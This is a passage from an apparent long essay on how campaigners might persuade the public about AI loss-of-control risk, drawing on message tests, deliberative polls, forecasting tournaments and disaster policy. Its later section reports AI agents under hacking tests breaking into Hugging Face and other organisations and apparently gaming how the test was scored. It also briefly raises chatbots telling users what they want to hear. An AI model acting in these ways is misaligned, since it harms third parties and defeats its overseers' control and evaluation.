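Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then telling the Hugging Face story, then describing future dangers and finally asking for specific rules. The advice is sensible, but the tests don't isolate what worked. Nobody heard the same material in the opposite order, and the August script also admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Respondents thought the rival script, which promised cures and abundance, was full of weak arguments, but AI companies might have written a better one.

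The people running these tests mostly want AI regulated or study how to build movements, and who paid is often unclear:

| Test | Participants | How extinction did | Who ran it and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,063 Americans | Last of six themes | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations staff; no funder named |
| Social Change Lab, March 2026, as told in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | 3,467 British adults | Lowest of the harms tested | Social Change Lab; no funder named |
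| Engagious, July and August 2026 | American conservatives and liberals, number not given | Plausible to conservatives only after a real incident | Engagious; no client named |

In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 to run tests like these. It listed the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among its recent supporters but did not link either to this project.

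### Whether support over jobs would extend to superintelligence

The worry about starting with nearer harms is that people will stop objecting once they get what they asked for. For example, Anthropic promised in early 2026 to cover the extra energy costs of its data centres, and most of the big technology companies made similar pledges, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network. If the companies keep these pledges, households that objected only to their electricity bills will have no reason left to object.

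Trippenbach and colleagues hope for what they call "spillover". If a chatbot contributes to a child's death, public demands for action could lead Parliament to require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against a catastrophe. They admit that this isn't automatic, and that campaigns may stall at age limits and content warnings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a British precedent. Molly Russell, a teenager, died after Instagram's algorithm had shown her harmful content, and the Online Safety Act that followed covered much more than the cause of her death. But the act still deals with harmful content and how platforms handle it. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm isn't checking whether it would resist being shut down, so someone would still have to add that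 test and explain why it was needed.

How much this matters depends on which policy is necessary. In July, Engagious found that respondents supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, a duty to report incidents, export controls on chips and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Campaigners who would be content with these measures can probably get public support without mentioning extinction. None of the six is a ban on superintelligence, though. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that American voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation.

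The two sides could campaign together for an off switch. MIRI asks governments to prepare one now, meaning the legal and practical arrangements for halting dangerous AI development. In the same poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 83% of Republicans. A government could set one up for many reasons. But using it would mean shutting down a profitable industry, perhaps before anyone had been hurt, and ministers would do that only if they believed the argument about losing control.

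### Agreement without priority

The corresponding worry about leading with extinction is that people agree and then think about something else. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a YouGov poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 84% said Congress should make sure somebody deals with the risk of losing control of AI. But respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement, without having to choose between AI and other concerns such as the price of food.

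*Effective AI Outreach* cites an American survey in which 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI's negative effects in everyday life. The post calls this surprising and says one would expect everyone in the 22% to be very worried. The result may not be so strange, since most people aged 50 expect to be dead in 50 years and don't spend the day worrying about it.

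Low priority is a problem for nearer harms as well as for extinction. When the Seismic Foundation found that people ranked AI low among their concerns, it was asking about AI as a whole, including the effects on jobs and children that its staff recommend talking about. But people ranked unemployment and mental health higher, so a campaigner who connects AI to those issues can draw on some of the concern people already have about them. A campaigner who talks about extinction has no similar concern to draw on, except perhaps nuclear war.

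MIRI might reply that it needs a different kind of support. Its main audience is policymakers and their advisers, and it leaves protests to other groups. A few dozen officials who understand the whole argument could write a treaty, which even a million angry voters couldn't do. But a legislature would still have to ratify the treaty against heavy industry lobbying, and its members would want to know how many of their voters cared.

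## What changes when people hear the whole argument

Most campaigners, whether they begin with extinction or with jobs, expect that people who heard the whole argument about losing control of AI would share their worry. Sceptics expect that people who examined it carefully would see its weak steps. Researchers can test both predictions by asking people for their views before and after giving them time and good material. They have done this for decades with other subjects, and a few times with AI.

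### When more information divides people

The campaigners' expectation is a version of the deficit model, the view that people reject expert claims mainly because they lack information. Critics often trace the model to a 1985 report in which the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, urged scientists to explain their work to the public.

The sociologist Brian Wynne became one of its best-known critics by studying sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills, and the government stopped them selling their sheep. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. They had based this on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but on the peaty hills the grass kept taking it up, and some farms were still under restrictions in 2012. The farmers had good reasons to distrust the scientists, and a lecture on radioactivity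 wouldn't have restored their trust.

Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to it. Their knowledge may be part of the reason, but people who already like science probably also learn more of it, so the surveys can't show that teaching people science makes them like it more.

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the effect of information in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). They surveyed about 1,850 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some read only a brief definition, while others also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and another on its possible risks. The researchers compared people who respect authority and dislike interference with business with people who favour equality and collective action.

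Among people who read only the definition, about 61% of each group thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the two balanced paragraphs, the figures were about 86% for the pro-business group and 23% for the egalitarians, so the same information moved the groups in opposite directions.

Like nanotechnology in 2009, AI risk is unfamiliar and not yet associated with one party, so a balanced explanation of it might also divide people by their values. But participants in the nanotechnology experiment read only two paragraphs, which takes less than a minute. They learned that nanotechnology had risks but not how to judge how serious those risks were, so it's not surprising that they relied on what they already thought about industry. The experiment is better evidence about short versions of an argument than about long ones.

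A 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans is more discouraging for the deficit model. Kahan and another group of colleagues found that people with opposing values disagreed more about climate change if they were good at science and mathematics. By then the parties had been fighting over climate for years. People who are good with evidence may also be good at finding reasons to keep agreeing with their own side.

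### Asking people to explain a policy themselves

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain policies themselves instead of explaining the policies to them. Americans rated how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then wrote out, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not become more moderate.

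Asking people to explain their position step by step would be very useful in debates about AI if it worked. A campaigner could ask someone who says "we'd just switch it off" to describe how, and a sceptic could ask someone who expects extinction to describe each stage. The people answering might become less certain without hearing any new facts.

Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 1,054 people in total. Participants again discovered they understood less than they had thought, but their positions did not become more moderate. Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Marc-Lluís Vives later reported that the exercise moderates people's views on policies they judge by results, but not on those tied to their deepest values. That difference may explain the conflicting findings, though this explanation needs more testing.

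Asking people to explain how something would work has limited use, even if it does show them gaps in their knowledge. Someone who can't explain how engineers would shut down a superintelligence has learned that they don't know how it would be done, but that isn't a reason to think the engineers would fail.

### An hour at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of the whole argument on a general audience was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes presenting the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One was that language models learn from human writing, and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked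 questions for another 13 minutes.

Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports, the average among the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they said they already knew:

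| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers and self-described experts had given similar estimates beforehand, so the difference between them arose during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections. That's possible, but 20% of ten experts is only two people. The newcomers' result depends on more people, but still only nine of the 15 raised their estimates.

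The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for participants overall. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than becoming confused, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend a talk with that title are presumably more open to the argument than those who don't.

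The study had no control group either, so some people may have changed their answers just because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Others may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after hearing the talk, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered the first survey but couldn't be matched to a second, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the rise is exaggerated. Nobody followed up a month later to see whether the change lasted. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study.

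The event included both the argument and objections to it, so the two surveys can't show how each affected belief. A third survey after the first 13 minutes would have shown whether belief rose during the talk and fell during the questioning, and would have taken about a minute.

Perhaps most surprisingly, 61% of the 89 people chose the same range before and after. The ranges were up to 20 points wide, so some of those people probably changed their minds a little within a range. Even so, one of the argument's most practised advocates had an hour with a friendly audience and didn't convert many people.

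### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

People may need more than an hour to consider a long argument. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament in which 169 people debated online from June to October. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The institute gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

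Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the debates to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In some that made no progress, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one random philosopher. Others went better, usually because somebody pointed out a fact the other person had missed.

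During the tournament, AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%. Superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" because the two groups converged very little. He said persuasion might explain the experts' change, but so might the news during those months.

The tournament had taken place on a website, without anyone guiding the arguments. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The table gives the median answer in each group:

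| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 specialists | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists |
| Hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
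| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI after GPT-4 came out. So the collaboration's arguments probably explain little of even that small shift.

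Both groups understood the other side's arguments and could summarise them well, during the project and in later surveys. This is close to the test of whether an argument's length or its weakness is the obstacle, in which people restate the argument before saying whether they believe it. Sceptics who could state the argument still gave its conclusion about a one-in-800 chance of coming true this century. For these 11 people, at least, the obstacle was not a lack of explanation.

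Sceptics of AI risk doubted that theoretical arguments with several steps are useful for forecasting, while the group concerned about AI risk gave them more weight. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The two groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

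The sceptics would have paid more attention to a demonstration. One question was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this very unlikely, but said a positive finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. On average, though, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

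*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lack of movement in the earlier tournament would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It would make more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the dates were too distant for the results to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

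This doesn't show that the sceptics were right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. Karger had warned that short-term accuracy might not reveal who was right about extinction, because people who disagreed about the risk made fairly similar short-term forecasts.

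Failing to agree may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many came away with a more precise idea of when each theory holds.

The forecasters agreed more about how much the risk matters. One sceptic wrote that for their group "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of most people dying than to a 25% chance. Karger has wondered whether researchers should stop trying to reconcile the probabilities and instead ask whether both sides would accept the same policies.

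### Why newcomers and long-standing opponents respond differently

At Harvard, estimates rose by more than six percentage points in an hour. The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the question, and their estimates moved by 0.02 points. Part of this difference comes from measuring change in percentage points, so it does not necessarily mean that newcomers are open-minded and sceptics are stubborn.

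A person who learns something new should multiply their odds by a ratio, which is how much likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio

Measured by the change in odds, the sceptics moved nearly as much as the Harvard audience. The audience went from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. An equally persuaded forecaster who started at 0.10% would end at 0.13%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, a ratio of 1.2.

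The comparison is rough, because it uses averages for one group and medians for the other, and many forecasters said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. But it shows why even good evidence can leave a large gap. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves someone from 25% to 77%, but moves someone at 0.10% only to 1%. To get from 0.10% to the concerned group's final 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 250, and few arguments about the future are that strong.

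People who have already heard an argument also have less to learn from hearing it again. An expert who took it into account years ago would be wrong to count it a second time. That could explain why attendees at Harvard who knew a great deal hardly changed their minds, even if none of them were closed-minded.

The forecasters were a special case because the institute chose them for their disagreement. Anyone easily persuaded by the usual arguments had probably already changed sides or settled in the middle, and wouldn't have qualified for either group. Most voters are more like the Harvard newcomers in what they know, but are probably less willing to listen.

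But newcomers' estimates are easy to move for reasons unrelated to the argument. During the tournament project, researchers also asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and the median estimate was 2%. After the researchers showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their real probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike, the median fell to one in 30 million.

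Nobody had given these people a reason to think AI was safe. When the researchers removed the lowest numbers from the list, several people picked the new lowest number, perhaps to show that they thought the risk was tiny. A short list of numbers changed the public's answer far more than an hour of argument changed the Harvard audience's. A campaigner who reports that newcomers raised their estimates by 12 points should also check whether the newcomers could explain why.

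### Citizens' panels on genes and reactors

A panel of citizens has more time than an audience at a talk, and if the organisers choose its members well, they won't be people who volunteered because they already had strong views. Governments have used such panels for technical disputes.

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether bacteria altered in this way could escape and cause disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held heated public hearings, and the city council got the riskier experiments suspended while a new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board looked into them.

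The board had eight members, all local residents, including a nurse, a doctor and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They spent about 100 hours over roughly four months studying documents, questioning scientists on both sides and deliberating. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines plus some extra precautions. The council made these rules law the following month, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

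Eight people with no training in the field worked through a technical argument about a danger that nobody had yet observed, and they produced rules that researchers could accept. But the city chose the members rather than drawing names at random. Their job was also easier than a superintelligence panel's would be, because they could recommend sealed laboratories and other precautions against escape that people already understood. For AI, the main dispute is whether any such precaution would work.

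South Korea used a larger, random panel in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but builders had already finished more than a quarter of the work. A neutral committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of them to represent the country. They received a booklet and online lectures with arguments from both sides, and 471 completed a final three-day session with experts and small-group discussions. The committee surveyed them as they went along. The last column, which leaves out undecided people, comes from Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*:

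| Stage | Resume building | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After studying the materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

Over a third of the panel began undecided, and almost all of them had reached an opinion by the end. They divided in roughly the same proportions as those who already had one, which is why the last column alone makes it look as if the exercise achieved nothing.

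When the committee asked the participants to choose, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors. Just over half also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The government accepted both answers within days. It resumed construction and kept its plan to phase out nuclear power, though a later president reversed that plan. Moon gave up an election promise because of the 471 participants' conclusion, and he could do so without appearing to give in to the industry.

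The Shin-Kori panel was a form of deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample before and after its members study balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. Discussion sometimes divides people, as the paragraphs on nanotechnology did and as opponents of the deficit model might expect. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, about half of which found that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it reduced it.

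Goyal and colleagues argue that this question misses whether people change places in the order from most to least supportive. Everyone on a panel could move a little towards the middle while staying in the same order. Or some supporters could become doubters while some doubters became supporters, which suggests that they had listened. In two online polls with more than 7,800 participants in total, deliberation changed this order more than just answering the survey twice did, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

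In a third event, the researchers studied 6,232 statements from small-group discussions. Opinions tended to move towards the side that received more support in the discussion, especially when speakers gave good reasons. Whether a point was new made no comparable difference. If the same holds for AI, an explainer should spend time on why each step is plausible rather than on adding more scenarios. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the reasons experimentally, though, so they can't be sure it caused the changes.

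### What panels have discussed about AI

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 more from Colorado took part in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas like employment, health care and housing, as well as what rights consumers should have and who should be legally responsible. The law doesn't cover generative AI such as chatbots.

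In a Norwegian poll, participants discussed using AI to help decide where refugees should live, which unemployed people should get help and which prisoners should get parole. *Knowledge and Support for AI in the Public Sector* (2024), by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, reports that participants supported these uses more after learning about them. The researchers could attribute the change to the event because the study had a control group.

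The Norwegian result is what the deficit model predicts, since people who knew more were more favourable. At Harvard, people who learned more became more worried. The two results are compatible because the Norwegians were learning about a parole system that officials would supervise, while the Americans were learning about a superintelligence that nobody could supervise. Together they show that educating the public about AI has no single effect, so a company and a campaign group could both sincerely favour it while expecting opposite results.

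Meta, the owner of Facebook, has also worked with the Stanford lab on forums about AI. In 2023 participants discussed questions such as how humanlike chatbots should be and which sources they should use. None of these panels was asked to decide whether people could lose control of AI, and extinction risk seems to have had no equivalent of Shin-Kori. Panels usually examine a decision that a government or company is about to make, and there were hardly any such decisions about superintelligence until bans were proposed in 2026.

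A panel on the subject would be worth holding even though most people wouldn't attend, because voters could use the verdict of people with no money or reputations at stake as a cue. Some evidence suggests that voters would do this. Before Oregon's 2010 election, a panel of 24 citizens studied a proposal for longer prison sentences, and most of them opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that voters who read the panel's one-page statement became much less likely to support the proposal.

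The hardest part would be writing the booklet. In Korea, both sides could at least agree on what a reactor was and how much of it had been built. For AI, the organisers would have to decide how many pages to give to Hinton, to LeCun and to people who think the whole subject is a distraction from discrimination and lost jobs. Any split would annoy somebody, so it would help to let each camp write its own pages and answer the others.

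### Chatbots as explainers

Panels are expensive and can teach only a few hundred people at a time. A chatbot can explain the six steps to anyone who asks, at any length, and go back over step 2 as often as needed. It can also find out which everyday belief keeps a person from understanding the argument, as ControlAI's advisers do in their private briefings.

The best evidence that hearing the whole argument can change minds comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot answered the specific evidence they gave, and their belief fell by about a fifth on average. The effect was still there two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the facts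 seem to matter more than trust in machines. This supports the deficit model. Explanations may do better when they address a person's own reasons than when everyone reads the same short text.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbots change people's minds in the same direction as deliberation does. It used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel as a control.

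About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average views tended to shift in the same direction as in the original polls, on both the American political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). Talking about travel had no such effect. So ten minutes with a chatbot can change people's views in somewhat the same way as a well-organised weekend with other citizens, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

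In the polls, Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10, but there was no sign of this after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas a stranger with different politics usually doesn't, but they didn't test this. If so, it would matter a lot for AI risk, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone would make worried people more worried and sceptics more dismissive.

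Chatbot makers also have a lot at stake in what people think about AI. Hewitt and colleagues say it would be especially concerning if a chatbot moved people away from the results of deliberation in a way that benefited its maker. OpenAI might prefer ChatGPT to reassure users so that they don't demand regulation. If critics like Kayser-Bril are right that fear is good for business, it might prefer ChatGPT to alarm them. The models in this experiment weren't instructed to persuade anyone, and earlier research has found larger effects when models are. Users couldn't easily tell which instructions a company had given.

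Asking a second chatbot may not help much. In the study, six models from competing companies showed no significant overall difference in how they affected people's opinions. People still rated some models as much more compelling than others, so their impressions were a poor guide to how much a conversation had influenced them. If the models share blind spots, their agreement is like that of Goldman's followers, who add nothing to the first expert's opinion.

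A regulator could compare how chatbots change people's views on AI risk with how a fair deliberation changes them. But DeliberationBench can only use questions that real panels have already discussed, and none of those are about loss of control over AI. Simulated panels can't yet replace real ones. Jang and colleagues gave AI models the profiles of real people from the Shin-Kori survey and had them debate the reactors. All six models produced a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel had voted to finish it. The results were roughly the same even when each simulated citizen was given only its own arguments.

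## When incidents take the place of explanation

Very few people will ever listen to an hour of argument about AI, and fewer still will sit on a panel, but many more will hear on the news that something has gone wrong. An accident can convince people that there is a problem without explaining how the technology works. People were angry when oil from a tanker killed sea otters, even if they knew nothing about tanker design. Once convinced, they may support a remedy without following the argument for it.

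### How an incident gets onto the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of this in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as three streams of activity. In the problem stream, many problems compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public mood is. When the three come together, a "window of opportunity" opens and a new policy can pass. Most windows close before a policy passes, and people who miss one have to wait for the next. A proposal usually has to be ready before the issue gets attention, because attention moves on before anyone can write a good law.

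Statistics alone seldom make officials act, so Kingdon thought most problems need "a little push". He called one kind of push a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on or even a policymaker's personal experience.

Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, narrowed the term "focusing event" so that researchers could measure it. He defined a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals possible future harm to one. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much effect an event will have. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because rival campaigners fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

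### The Exxon Valdez and a bill that already existed

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. By then Congress had been trying to pass an oil spill law for fourteen years. A House committee held the first hearings in 1975, and the full House passed a bill in five of the next six Congresses. The Senate passed bills twice, but the two chambers couldn't agree on whether a federal law should override the states' clean-up funds.

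A bill on oil pollution was ready before the Exxon Valdez spill made the problem visible to everyone. NOAA, the US ocean agency, records that Representative Walter Jones had introduced the latest version on 16 March 1989, eight days before the accident. NOAA (2015) credits photographs of oil-covered birds and otters with shocking the country and helping to produce the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Even so, the law took nearly 17 months. The Senate passed its bill that August and the House in November. Little happened for months afterwards because the legislation was complicated and controversial, according to Crow's *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (1990). The Texas Observer (1990) described two sticking points that June. Oil companies opposed a requirement to build tankers with double hulls, and they wanted federal law to override stricter state liability laws. Pictures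 of dead otters couldn't settle either dispute, because everyone involved already opposed oil spills.

Negotiators broke the deadlock at the end of June. The Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Break Deadlock on Oil Spill Bill* (1990) reports that the House side dropped a plan to join two international treaties, which senators thought would set tanker owners' liability too low. Both chambers then passed the bill unanimously. The *Exxon Valdez* accident had got the bill moving, and Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous vote to public concern about that spill and about three smaller ones that had happened within 24 hours of one another.

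The Oil Pollution Act phased in double hulls, let states keep their stricter laws and set up a compensation fund. It also made the owners of larger tankers liable for at least $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was greater, according to Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. For a ship of 100,000 gross tons, that minimum is $120 million. The *Exxon Valdez* cleanup cost more than $2 billion in the first two years.

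In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasts this spill with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which led to fewer concrete changes. Radiation was invisible, unlike oil on a beach, and politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

### Why attention falls again

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention to most American "crises" follows a cycle that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. At first, only specialists worry about the problem. Then the public discovers it, becomes alarmed and wants to solve it quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as people get discouraged or bored and turn to another problem. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it did at the start, and organisations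 founded when interest was highest may carry on working.

Downs thought this happens mostly to problems that hurt a minority of people at any one time, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting for long. AI fits the first two quite well but may not fit the third, since AI companies keep releasing systems that can do new things.

Although public attention declines, Birkland thinks a focusing event can lead to lasting changes, as the attacks of 11 September did in airport security. But reformers have to get their law or new agency while people still care.

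### From the July breach to the September warnings

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

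On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

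Staff also issued warnings during the same weeks. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter in late July. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger supported him, and Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself.

The Hugging Face breach meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and it harmed an identifiable company. But the public learned about it in instalments over six weeks, and there were no photographs comparable to those of oil-covered otters after a spill. In August, most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of it.

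The summer as a whole may have been more like an epidemic. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it developed over months and experts had expected something like it. Epidemics usually get political attention through indicators such as case counts, and a rapid rise in these can push a problem onto the agenda much as an accident does. Each new disclosure about AI agents worked a bit like another reported case. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a window for new policy rarely opens after a single event and is more likely to open after people have seen the same problem several times.

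### Which steps of the argument people could see

The incidents gave people evidence for some steps of the loss-of-control argument but very little for others:

| Step | What people could see | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers train AI rather than program it | Nothing directly | Who, if anyone, "told it to do that" |
| 2. Training can produce unintended goals | Agents pursued something their developers hadn't intended | Whether better training would prevent this |
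| 3. AI systems pursue goals over long periods | Hundreds of agents worked on an attack over three days | How much longer and harder a task they could manage |
| 4. Power helps with almost any goal | Agents broke into a company to get information they could use | Whether they would also seek money, computers and influence |
| 5. Somebody deploys such a system anyway | Little, because the agents were in tests | Whether a company would knowingly sell a system with this fault |
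| 6. People cannot undo the mistake | Nothing, because people stopped the agents | Whether people could stop much more capable ones |

Step 3 benefited most from the attack. Someone who knows that hundreds of agents took part in it is unlikely to still think that AI only answers everyday questions. METR's findings also give a fairly literal example of step 2. The agents' developers at OpenAI wanted to measure how good they were at hacking, but the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

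But someone who read only the headlines could easily miss this. They would learn that a company had tested its AI on hacking and that the AI had hacked somebody, which sounds like a machine doing what it was told. Someone who holds the everyday belief at step 1 can hear about every incident without changing their mind.

The incidents provide no evidence that AI could cause human extinction, since nobody died and people regained control. But the incidents do show a weakness in the reply "we'd just switch it off". People can't switch off a system until they know it is doing something wrong, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

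A listener who gave each of the six steps an 80% chance before July would have given the conclusion a 26% chance. If the news raised each of the first three steps to 99%, which is generous for step 1, the conclusion would rise to 50%. For a sceptic who gave steps 1 to 5 the same 80% but step 6 only 10%, the same news would raise the conclusion from 3% to 6%. Both could learn a lot from the summer's news and still disagree about almost everything that had mattered to them before it.

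### The view that these were badly run tests

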